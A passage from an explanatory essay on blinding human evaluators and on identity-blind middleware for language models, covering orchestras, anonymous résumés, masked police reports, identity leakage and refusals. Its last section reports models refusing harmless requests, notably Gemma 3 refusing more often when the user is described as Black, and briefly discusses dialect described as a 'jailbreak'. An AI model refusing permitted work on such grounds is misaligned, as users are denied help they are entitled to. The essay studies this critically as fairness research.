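Deleting the name still wouldn't make the results stable. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large change in the final sentence, running the model again with the same name also produced an unusually large change. Two applicants with identical résumés and no names could therefore get quite different summaries by chance. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each case twice under the same name and, if the two versions differ widely, sending it to a person. This would catch about three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a name, without anyone needing to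 know the applicant's race or gender.

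## What happened when human evaluators were blinded

Name audits measure how much an applicant's name hurts their chances. The obvious remedy is blinding, or hiding identity from whoever makes the judgment. Orchestras, scientific conferences, employers and prosecutors have tried it. It has helped disadvantaged groups in some places and hurt them in others, depending largely on whether the evaluators had been marking those groups down or favouring them.

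The closest counterpart to identity-blind middleware for human evaluators is software used in California to mask race in police reports before a prosecutor first reads them. The software removes most of the clues it targets, but its developers haven't yet published the results of a large trial testing whether it changes who gets charged.

### Orchestra auditions

Most major American orchestras began putting a screen between the player and the jury in the 1970s and 1980s. Some also rolled out a carpet, because footsteps could reveal a player's sex. Without a carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes, and would then make the footsteps for her.

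*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) uses audition records for 7,065 musicians at eight orchestras. The screens that hid musicians from the judges weren't assigned at random, but orchestras adopted them at different times and for different rounds, so Goldin and Rouse could compare how the same musician did with and without one. Comparing the same musician matters because, across all musicians, women did slightly worse than men behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse suspect that screens drew weaker female players into the auditions, though they couldn't confirm it.

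The table covers musicians who auditioned for a given round both with and without a screen. The last column gives Goldin and Rouse's estimates of how much the screen changed a woman's chance of advancing relative to a man's, with standard errors in brackets.

| Round | Women, no screen | Women, screen | Men, no screen | Men, screen | Effect for women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 19.3% of 93 | 28.6% of 112 | 22.5% of 187 | 20.2% of 247 | +11.1 (6.7) |
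| Semifinal | 56.8% of 44 | 38.5% of 65 | 29.5% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | 8.7% of 23 | 23.5% of 17 | 13.3% of 15 | 0% of 12 | +33.1 (18.1) |

Newspapers and textbooks have since repeated the paper's conclusion that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by 50% in certain preliminary rounds and severalfold in finals. The statistician Andrew Gelman complained that he couldn't work out where the 50% came from. According to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), Goldin replied that it covers only people who applied under both procedures, and only certain rounds. The table supports this, since it shows a rise from 19.3% to 28.6%, an increase of 48%. The figure for finals is much less reliable, because it compares four wins by women behind a screen with two wins without one.

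None of the three estimates reaches about twice its standard error, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation. In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Jonatan Pallesen shows that the p-value of the only statistically significant result for finals rises from 0.042 to 0.33 after a correction for the eight tests in the same table. That result also concerns whether women did better with a screen than without one, not whether they gained relative to men.

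Gelman agreed with the criticism but pointed out that Goldin and Rouse had been open about the weaknesses all along (quoted in Graph Paper Diaries, *From the Archives*, 2019). They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of being hired by 1.1 percentage points over a whole audition, with a standard error of 1.3. Personnel lists from 11 orchestras suggest that blind auditions made a new member 7.5 points more likely to be a woman, but chance could explain that too. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after blind auditions began. The screen may well have helped, but the audition data are too limited to show how much.

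### Peer review

In an experiment at the 2017 computer science conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM), each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. In *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. They found no statistically significant bias against women.

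In this case, blinding mostly removed an advantage held by people who already had many others. Statisticians later showed that the test Tomkins and colleagues used can indicate bias where there is none, so the exact multipliers may be unreliable.

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software conferences to name each paper's authors if they could. Although a paper's topic and citations can give away who wrote it, between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

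Hiding a musician's identity in an orchestra audition is easier than hiding who wrote a scientific paper. Each candidate plays set excerpts for 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves little room for a personal style. Musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that jurors who tried to guess who was playing were usually wrong. A chat message is more like a scientific paper, because the writer chooses both the subject and the words.

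### Anonymous job applications

Trials of anonymous applications give the most varied results. Parts of the Swedish city of Gothenburg hid names and other identifying details from managers filling municipal jobs. *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2012) compared about 3,500 applications made with and without the procedure. Women and people of non-Western origin both became more likely to reach an interview, but only women got more job offers. Managers meet candidates at interviews, so any bias that blinding had prevented could return there.

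Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency ran a pilot of anonymous job applications with eight organisations and more than 8,500 applicants. Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann (2012), in *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe*, concluded that the effect depended on how each employer had been hiring before. Anonymity could remove existing discrimination, but it could also stop an employer from favouring a group it wanted more of. In a separate randomized experiment with new economics PhDs, the same researchers found that women were more likely than men to get an interview when employers saw ordinary applications, but not when the applications were anonymous.

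In a French trial, anonymous résumés made minority candidates less likely to get interviews, though they were meant to help them. The public employment service invited firms to take part, then randomly chose which volunteers would receive résumés without names. The minority group consisted of immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods. With ordinary résumés, about one in ten of these candidates got an interview, compared with one in eight of the others. With anonymous résumés, the rates were about one in 22 and one in six. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, attribute part of this result to the firms that volunteered, which had been treating minority candidates better than the firms that refused.

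*Going Blind to See More Clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 Australian public servants shortlisted candidates for a hypothetical senior job, with or without identifying details. Participants who could see the details were 2.9% more likely to shortlist the women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist the men. They were also 8.6% more likely to shortlist women from ethnic minorities. Because the job wasn't real, participants may have favoured women and minorities more than they would at work. Still, in an organisation where evaluators do favour women, hiding names would lower the number of women on the shortlist.

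### Favouritism and context that blinding removes

Evaluators who can see identity sometimes use it to favour a disadvantaged person, and a screen stops that as effectively as it stops prejudice. Such favouring may explain an odd result in the orchestra data. Women advanced from the semifinals nearly twice as often as men when the jury could see them, but about as often as men when it couldn't. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees were deliberately sending women through to the finals.

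Some prosecutors may do something similar. *Justice without Sight?*, an article on California's law, describes Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 criminal cases in North Carolina. Prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on bias sent Black defendants with criminal records to prison less often than white defendants whose cases looked similar on paper. Such prosecutors can't make this adjustment if they can't see race. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one sees the adjustment as fair compensation or as discrimination.

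Anonymising résumés can also remove information that helps a candidate. An employer may forgive a spell of unemployment if they see that the candidate comes from a poor neighbourhood, where work is harder to find. An anonymous résumé still shows the gap but leaves out the neighbourhood, so the employer no longer has that reason to forgive it. Behaghel and colleagues found evidence that this had happened in the French trial. It is a more awkward problem than favouritism, because the employer was arguably reading the record more accurately with the extra information.

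### Guessing from what remains

Evaluators may also replace a hidden fact with a guess. The best evidence concerns "ban the box" laws, which many US states and cities have passed to stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help people with convictions. They also hoped to narrow the racial gap in employment, because Black men are more likely to have a conviction.

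Suppose an employer won't interview anyone with a conviction, and believes that 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. When the application form includes a question about convictions, a Black applicant with a clean record can show it. Removing the question makes race more useful to the employer for guessing who has a conviction. An employer who relies on these beliefs will then treat each Black applicant as a 30% risk and each white applicant as a 10% risk, whatever their actual records.

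In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred application forms from asking about criminal records. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterwards.

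Whether this reduced employment is less certain. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) used a large government survey to estimate that the laws cut employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. When Burton and Wasser later corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws, the estimate from that survey stayed about the same, but a second, much larger survey no longer showed a detectable effect. The evidence that employers guess therefore comes mainly from the strong experiment on callbacks, and much less from employment data.

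Guessing can also spread the harm to everyone. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) raise the possibility that a prosecutor in a county where most arrested people belong to one disadvantaged group will assume that every masked suspect belongs to that group. The prosecutor would then treat all masked suspects equally badly.

### Masking race in police reports

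Prosecutors in the United States usually decide whether to charge someone after reading a police report, which may state a person's race and often includes names and addresses that suggest it. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, built software to mask these cues and tried it at a large district attorney's office. The software replaces each name with a numbered role, such as "Victim 1", so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It replaces mentions of race, hair colour, eye colour and neighbourhood with labels that show what kind of detail was removed, but it doesn't mask "black" in "black jacket". It also masks officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed.

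The report keeps the suspect's and victim's sex because a prosecutor may need it to judge whether a fight was mutual. The developers had in effect checked by hand whether sex was relevant, once for a whole class of documents.

To test the masking, a member of the research team read pairs of masked reports and tried to pick the one involving a Black suspect. The researcher's AUC was 0.70. AUC is the chance of ranking a random case involving a Black suspect above a random case that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistical models scored 0.63 when given only the alleged crime, 0.75 when given the masked report, and 0.92 when given the full file without the stated race. Masking therefore removed much of the information about race, but an experienced prosecutor might still notice clues that the researcher missed.

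The prosecutor makes a provisional decision from the masked report. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reads the full file, makes the final decision and has to explain any change. The pilot recorded both decisions in 416 cases, and prosecutors changed their minds in 144 of them. They wanted to charge 68% of suspects at first and charged 57% in the end. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues wonder whether masking made prosecutors harsher by making suspects seem less like people. But prosecutors may instead have expected the full file to contain more evidence, or have chosen "charge" when in doubt to avoid having to justify switching to a charge later. The second review also included video and new reports, so masking can't account for all the reversals.

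Masking made no clear difference to final charging decisions. After adjustment for the type of case and the prosecutor, the odds of a charge in masked cases were 0.9 times those in unmasked cases (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects after a masked review and 51% without one, but after adjustment for other factors this difference could be due to chance. The office had shown little sign of racial bias in charging before the pilot, so masking had little bias to remove.

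California nevertheless made the procedure mandatory from January 2025. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a prosecutor who doesn't know the masked facts first decides only whether the case deserves a charge. A full review follows, and the office must record the reason if the decision changes. Offices may exempt some crimes, including homicides, domestic violence and hate crimes. Masking race in a hate crime case could remove evidence of the motive.

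Half of the state's 58 counties told Walia and colleagues that they use bc2, the team's successor to the pilot's tool. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It extracts the text of a report, then has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 find the narrative and mask it. A separate check compares the masked narrative with the original and rejects it if, apart from the expected masks, the model has changed more than a tenth of the characters. Query-rewriting software could easily use the same check, but it would miss small edits that change the meaning, such as adding or removing a "not".

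Walia and colleagues tested the masking on 1,067 police reports from around the country, counting a report as a failure if the software missed even one item. The latest version of bc2 masked everything the state requires in 96.7% of them. The law doesn't require masking locations, but bc2 also masks precise ones. When those are counted, the latest version failed on 6.7% of reports, down from 30.0% for the first version, which had missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers found and fixed such errors using the same reports, so the latest figures probably overstate slightly how well it works. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general tool for removing personal information, left at least one name in 66.6% of the reports, compared with 2.1% for bc2.

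Race can still be partly inferred from reports masked in full compliance with the law. Within a county, a model using clues from the unmasked reports distinguished white from non-white suspects with an AUC of 0.821. Removing the clues that the law covers lowered the AUC to 0.702, and removing everything bc2 targets lowered it to 0.627. These reductions are somewhat optimistic because the researchers removed whole categories of clue from the model, as if the software never missed one. A model with little beyond the alleged offence and county demographics scored 0.529, so some of the remaining signal comes from the details of the incident. Walia and colleagues would deliberately keep part of that signal. For example, they argue that a victim's words in African American English should usually stay as spoken, because a prosecutor needs an accurate record.

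None of this evidence shows whether prosecutors now treat people more equally. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) is a preregistered plan to randomize 49,000 cases at five sites and measure whether masked reviews narrow racial differences in charging. The researchers also planned to check whether prosecutors lose empathy and charge more people of every race. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had finished, but gave no results.

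### From human judges to language models

The Australian and French results are another reason to check which group a model favours before deleting names. The French problem with volunteers may also recur with developers, because those who install identity-blind middleware have probably already worked on bias. Their users may therefore have the least to gain.

Testing a model for bias is far easier than testing an audition jury. Goldin and Rouse needed musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and had only 40 appearances by women in the finals. A developer can run thousands of pairs of prompts that differ only in an identity cue, using a fresh copy of the model for each prompt, so there is little excuse for debating a middleware layer on evidence as thin as the orchestra data.

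A model can also stay blinded for longer than a human evaluator. Swedish managers eventually met the candidates and Californian prosecutors read the full file, whereas software can remove identity cues from every turn of a conversation. The prosecutors' full review could let bias back in, but it could also correct a mistake if masking had removed something important. A chatbot user who gets a poor answer to an edited question has no such protection unless the developer also generates an answer to the original question and compares the two, which roughly doubles the cost.

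*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that nine open-weight models could often identify an applicant's ethnic background from a résumé without a name, yet scored minority and Anglo candidates within 0.13 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The models apparently didn't act on their guesses, whereas an employer who guesses that an applicant has a criminal record has a reason to do so. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the résumés met every mandatory requirement and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so any discrimination would have been hard to detect.

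The ban-the-box result suggests a danger for middleware that removes stated cues but leaves dialect alone. A user might write in African American English and mention a chemistry degree while asking how a battery works. The model could infer from the degree that a technical answer is welcome. If the software deletes the degree as an irrelevant statement about education, only the dialect remains as a cue, and many models associate that dialect with low intelligence. Nobody in these trials tested a chatbot this way, but a developer could easily do so by comparing answers in both dialects, with and without the degree.

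## What still reveals identity after redaction

Text without names or stated identity cues often still suggests who wrote it. Researchers call this leakage. One remaining cue is usually weak evidence, but several together can be strong.

### How weak cues add up

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, and one user mentions netball, baking and a nursing course. Suppose also that each topic is three times as common among women as among men, and that the topics are independent, so that within either group, mentioning one doesn't make another more likely. Each cue then multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by three:

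$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or about 96%, although the message contains no name and no statement of gender.

Correlated cues add less. Netball practice, a netball coach and a netball injury tend to come together, so a user who mentions all three has given little more than one cue, and the probability stays near 75%. If the cues were only partly correlated, the second and third might each multiply the odds by 1.5, which gives 6.75 to 1, or about 87%. If only a tenth of the users were women, the starting odds would be lower, and even three independent cues would give odds of just 3 to 1.

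*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) shows that identity cues add up in résumés without names. The researchers had a model write 100 résumés for jobs advertised in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the languages, its F1 score for guessing gender was 0.47, about what chance would give. Adding the activities raised it to 0.77, then the volunteering to 0.86 and the hobbies to 0.98. For guessing ethnicity, its F1 score was about 0.97 with the languages alone. The researchers chose stereotypical details, such as baking pastries for women and building custom PCs for men, so real résumés probably reveal less.

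Most leakage studies test only whether a model can work out a user's identity from the text. People often cite leakage as evidence of biased answers, but that conclusion also requires showing that the model infers identity while answering an ordinary question, and that doing so changes the answer.

### Guessing the user from a chat history

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports the largest test on real conversations. The researchers collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They used Llama 3.3 70B to flag messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, and removed those messages. They then used the same model to predict each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining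 messages.

The model scored an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. With only the first 5% of each history, the model still scored 0.70 for country, 0.71 for gender and 0.41 for age.

The filter's rules didn't cover places or languages, which helps explain the country score, since writing in Portuguese is a strong hint that someone is Brazilian. The gender score is less impressive in terms of plain accuracy. The model was correct for 76% of users, but guessing "man" every time would have been correct for 66%.

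The averages also hide large differences between groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that the model identified correctly.

| Group | Users | First 25% of history | First 50% of history | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 46 | 51 | 50 |
| Men | 697 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Brazil | 205 | 94 | 92 | 81 |
| India | 456 | 85 | 88 | 95 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 66 | 68 | 75 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 41 | 47 | 53 |
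| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 52 | 70 | 69 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 57 | 50 | 51 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 38 | 35 | 35 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Giving the model four times as much text barely helped it recognize women, because one person's messages often repeat the same cue. A hundred messages about Linux are closer to one cue than to a hundred, and for a woman who programs, that cue suggested the wrong gender.

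### A default user

The model's mistakes followed a pattern. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. Of the 200 users whose country it got wrong, it placed 113 in the United States or Britain and most of the others in India. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes: it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and modern interests with young people. A model's explanation may not reveal how it reached a guess, but the errors are consistent with these stereotypes.

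After redaction, the model may still assume a default user. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks how to price her work as a software developer, and the middleware deletes the sentence saying who and where she is. If the model then treats her as an American man, it may suggest rates in dollars and explain US taxes, giving her a worse answer than if the middleware had kept the sentence.

The test doesn't show that this happens in ordinary chats. The model had to guess, and the gender prompt allowed only "male" or "female", so a default would appear even if the model assumes nothing about the user when it answers a question about software.

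In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", asked who had probably written each one, and counted how often the models declined to guess. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. The guesses usually described someone white, urban, educated and well off, and more often a man than a woman. Telling the models to abstain when a question gave no evidence eliminated most of these guesses, so models can avoid assuming a default user, at least when asked openly who the user is.

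### Résumés without names or languages

Language models can often infer ethnicity from a résumé even if an employer responds to the Singapore result by deleting the languages. Chen and Xiao tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed the same language, English, and differed only in a passage about community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic group 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. An audit that used only explicit cues would have missed these differences between models.

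A model can also add cues that the applicant never supplied. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés from 30 anonymous profiles of German job seekers, using 40 different names for each profile. The researchers then deleted the names and merged masculine and feminine job titles, such as "Berater" and "Beraterin" (consultant). A simple classifier based only on word use still identified the gender of the name for about 83% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 88% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with 50% for guessing. It could hardly tell whether the deleted name was German or Turkish.

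The main clue to gender was the word for "specialist". Both models used the gender-neutral "Fachkraft" more often for women. The researchers had merged "Fachmann" and its feminine form "Fachfrau" into one term, which GPT-4o-mini used more often for men. Gemini used "Profi" more often for men. Merging all four words would remove this clue, but only someone who had run such a test would know to do it. Hiding the name from the model that writes the text is more reliable, as with the summaries that Nghiem and colleagues tested.

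The German study supports only the claim that identity can be recovered. Leininger and colleagues say that leakage isn't direct evidence of discriminatory hiring. Their classifier was also built to detect gender, while a screening model has a different task and may not use the gender cues that remain.

### What a model infers while answering

There is less evidence about what models infer without being asked. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which users never stated their identity but asked about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits that carry stereotypes. They then probed each model's internal activity to see whether the model had linked the user to a group.

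After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, such as a love of miso soup, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But Llama described Korean street food and K-pop when a user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture".

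This is good evidence that a model can form an impression of users who haven't stated their identity, and some evidence that the impression affects its answers. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary questions, for two reasons. The researchers took the probe readings after adding the words "I think the race of this user is", which may have prompted the inference. The festival story also required some guess about the user's culture, which a question about overtime pay doesn't.

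Yida Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama 2's internal activity with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the words of the same conversations, without any language model, and it reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The probes could therefore have relied on cues in the wording, so their accuracy doesn't establish that Llama 2 had formed a representation of its user.

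Garg's criticism applies less to Neplenbroek and colleagues, who trained their probes only on introductions that stated an identity or gave none. Miso soup never appeared in those introductions, so the link to Asian identity must come from the model. However, the probe may be detecting an Asian topic rather than an inference by the model that the user is Asian.

The neutral conversations give mixed evidence on whether models assume a default user. For OLMo 2, and mostly for Llama, the probe's output stayed at "no information" about the user. But for age, both Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child" rather than the adult professional one might expect. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards "no information", stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It seems harder to stop a model from making assumptions about its user than to change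 which assumptions it makes.

Panda and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary answers. Three models answered each question without any mention of gender, then answered it again for a man and for a woman. The neutral answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the neutral answer's average distance was 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's.

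The difference could mean that the model assumed, without saying so, that a man was asking when it wrote the neutral answer. But a model told that a woman is asking about cybersecurity might also add advice about working in a field with few women. Her answer would then differ from the neutral one even if the model had assumed nothing about gender in the neutral one.

### Whether the cues change the result

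Tan and colleagues found that cues left in anonymous résumés affect hiring decisions. In one test, 18 models compared each résumé with the original, which had no personal details, and could declare a tie. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. In another test, the models scored each résumé separately, and only those with the highest score for a job counted as shortlisted. The average gap between groups was 6.3 points.

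The ranking of the eight groups was largely the same across models. Résumés suggesting Chinese men most often ranked highest, and those suggesting Indian or Malay women were near the bottom. Chance would produce some gap among eight groups, but it wouldn't explain why the rankings were so similar.

The tests show that the cues changed the results, but not whether they did so because the models inferred the applicant's identity. A model might favour an applicant in a robotics club because the club suggests technical skill, without inferring that the applicant is a man. Tan and colleagues point out that the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a smaller test where only the stated language differed, all four models favoured the version associated with Chinese applicants. But Mandarin could look useful to an employer in Singapore, where about three-quarters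 of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

What middleware should remove depends on why a robotics club affects the model's output. Deleting the club solves the problem if the model favors robotics clubs themselves, but if it favors the applicant because it infers from the whole résumé that he is a man, the hobbies may still support that inference.

The way an audit asks for a decision can also create apparent bias. Chen and Xiao had models compare résumés in pairs. When they forbade ties, the selection rate for minority candidates was 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

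A model that has to choose between equally good applicants must decide on something trivial. Here, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they also preferred résumés with a section on activities and interests. A small but consistent preference can produce a lopsided count of winners even if the model would normally rate the applicants as equal. This could still do harm where an employer's software forces a choice, because applicants would get the lopsided outcome.

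Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so a ban on ties can't explain their results. But their shortlisting rule magnifies small differences, because losing a single point can drop a résumé out of the top scores. This may partly explain why their findings differ from those of Chen and Xiao, whose models scored minority and Anglo candidates almost identically.

Even when a model represents identity internally, that information may barely affect its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how people from different demographic groups would answer survey questions. In one small component of the model, the distances between groups roughly matched the differences in their real opinions. But replacing the entire identity stated in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of the model's prediction error. This was one small model simulating surveys,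 and dialect and biography have large effects on other models' answers. Still, a probe that finds identity inside a model doesn't show that identity changes the answers, so the answers also need to be compared.

### What further removal costs

Most of the cues that remain after redaction are part of what people want to talk about. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million unfiltered messages. About 25% of those disclosures concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and 12% mood or personality. Age and gender together made up less than 2%. One donor asked why they felt low on oxygen after drinking milk tea in the early morning. The milk tea may hint at where the person lives, but removing it would also remove what the question is about.

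Language is even harder to hide. To conceal that a user writes in Portuguese, the middleware would have to translate both the question and the reply, and either translation could introduce errors.

An employer can remove the whole activities and interests section from a résumé, but this also removes evidence of skills and initiative. Removing only the lines that reveal identity may be less fair, because an applicant who volunteers at a mosque could lose that entry and seem to have done less than one who volunteers at an animal shelter.

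Replacing cues with misleading ones preserves more of the text but doesn't remove the information. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) showed this by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in medical case descriptions. GPT-4o-mini then leaned towards the wrong sex in 74% of the cases. A privacy score based only on the model's confidence in the correct sex ranked this method above all the others tested. But when told about the swap, the model gave the correct sex an average probability of 77%, up from 25%. The women whom Llama took for men would also count as well protected under this kind of score.

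The researchers also tested an editor that neutralized or deleted sex cues instead of reversing them. It reduced the AUC for classifying patients as male or female from 0.89 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. Some of the remaining clues are presumably medical facts, and deleting a mention of pregnancy to hide a patient's sex could make the advice dangerous.

The first deletions also tend to hide the least. In the netball example, removing one of the three independent cues lowers the probability that the user is a woman only from 96% to 90%, while removing the last one lowers it from 75% to 50%. If the user is asking about the nursing course, that cue has to stay. Removing the netball and the baking would still leave the probability at 75%, and the model would have less information about how much time the user has to study.

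## Refusals and safety facts about the user

Deleting a user's stated race can stop a model from refusing harmless requests because of the user's race, but the answer can become dangerous if the user's age, pregnancy or medication is deleted too. Middleware that removes stated cues therefore has to separate facts that only cause bias from those the model needs to answer safely.

### How a stated identity changes refusals

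The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from *Dialect vs Demographics*, in which Haq and Saldías asked two open models to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions of the prompt, a short biography introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man employed as a sales executive. The other three had no biography and phrased the instruction in standard English, African American English (AAE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

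This produced over 24,000 responses. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, so the results on refusals come only from Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how Gemma responded to 2,201 prompts in each version.

| Version of the prompt | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 7 | 630 | 28.9 |
| Stated White identity | 15 | 440 | 20.7 |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 6 | 408 | 18.8 |
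| No biography, standard English | 5 | 95 | 4.5 |
| No biography, AAE | 3 | 116 | 5.4 |
| No biography, Singlish | 2 | 16 | 0.8 |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimate that describing the user as Black rather than White in a short biography raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. The two biographies differed by one word, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the stated race must have caused it.

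But the White biography also raised the refusal rate, from 4.5% to 20.7%. That is about two-thirds of the increase that the Black biography produced, so most of the rise has little to do with being Black.

Haq and Saldías think identity words trigger the model's safety training, but the refusals are weak evidence for this. Only 38 of the 1,743 were hard refusals, in which Gemma explicitly declined. The rest were soft, and many of those asked the user for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to half a sentence.

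Haq and Saldías reply that real confusion would have been equally common in every version. That doesn't follow, because a biography might make the message look like a personal request with the main part missing. A biography that mentioned only the man's job would have helped separate the two explanations. Gemma also refused political prompts 8.2 points more often than gender prompts, which fits the safety explanation, but the political sentences may have been harder to finish.

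The difference between the Black and White biographies is still a fairness problem, and it is better supported than the explanation for it. A user who has to answer a needless question before getting help has received worse service, whatever caused the question.

### What dialect did to refusals

Haq and Saldías call dialect a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, because dialect prompts led to far fewer refusals than prompts with a biography. Most of that difference is explained by the dialect prompts having no biography. Compared with the standard English prompt without a biography, AAE led to slightly more refusals, and only Singlish led to fewer.

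The dialect was also synthetic. Haq and Saldías wrote one instruction in each dialect with help from language models, checked it against linguistic descriptions, and left the Wikipedia text in standard English. A quirk in that one instruction could have affected every result for the dialect.

For this model, deleting the biography would lower every group's refusal rate to about 4.5%. Rewriting Singlish into standard English would raise the refusal rate from 0.8% to about the same level. The two edits could therefore move refusals in opposite directions, and a developer who measures only their combined effect might miss this. Rewriting AAE would make almost no difference.

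The models also answered the dialect prompts less guardedly. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to estimate how negatively each reply portrayed its subject, compared with the original Wikipedia text. Replies to the prompts without a biography were about 0.023 more negative on a scale from 0 to 1.

That shift is small, and it isn't always harmful. In one example, about a former US congressman, Gemma told both the AAE user and the user with the White biography that he had served time in prison, but told the user with the Black biography only about his "legal troubles". The requests were all harmless, and Haq and Saldías leave open whether dialect would also help someone get an answer to a dangerous request.

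### How far the finding extends

Gemma may be unusual. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on one of 15 identities and then do simple tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness ratings, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Refusals also fell to almost nothing in newer Qwen models. Gemma's refusal rate instead rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

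Black and White identities drew the most refusals across all tasks, averaging 14.7% and 12.3%, compared with about 4% for "man" and "woman". As with Gemma 3, mentioning race at all seems to have mattered more than which race was mentioned. In these tests, however, the identity described the model's role, not the user.

Older evidence shows that refusals can also depend on proxies for identity. According to *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), GPT-3.5's refusal rates varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity. They also varied with the sports team the user supported, and had a correlation of 0.42 with the politics of the team's fans. Deleting the user's stated ethnicity would not have removed this cue.

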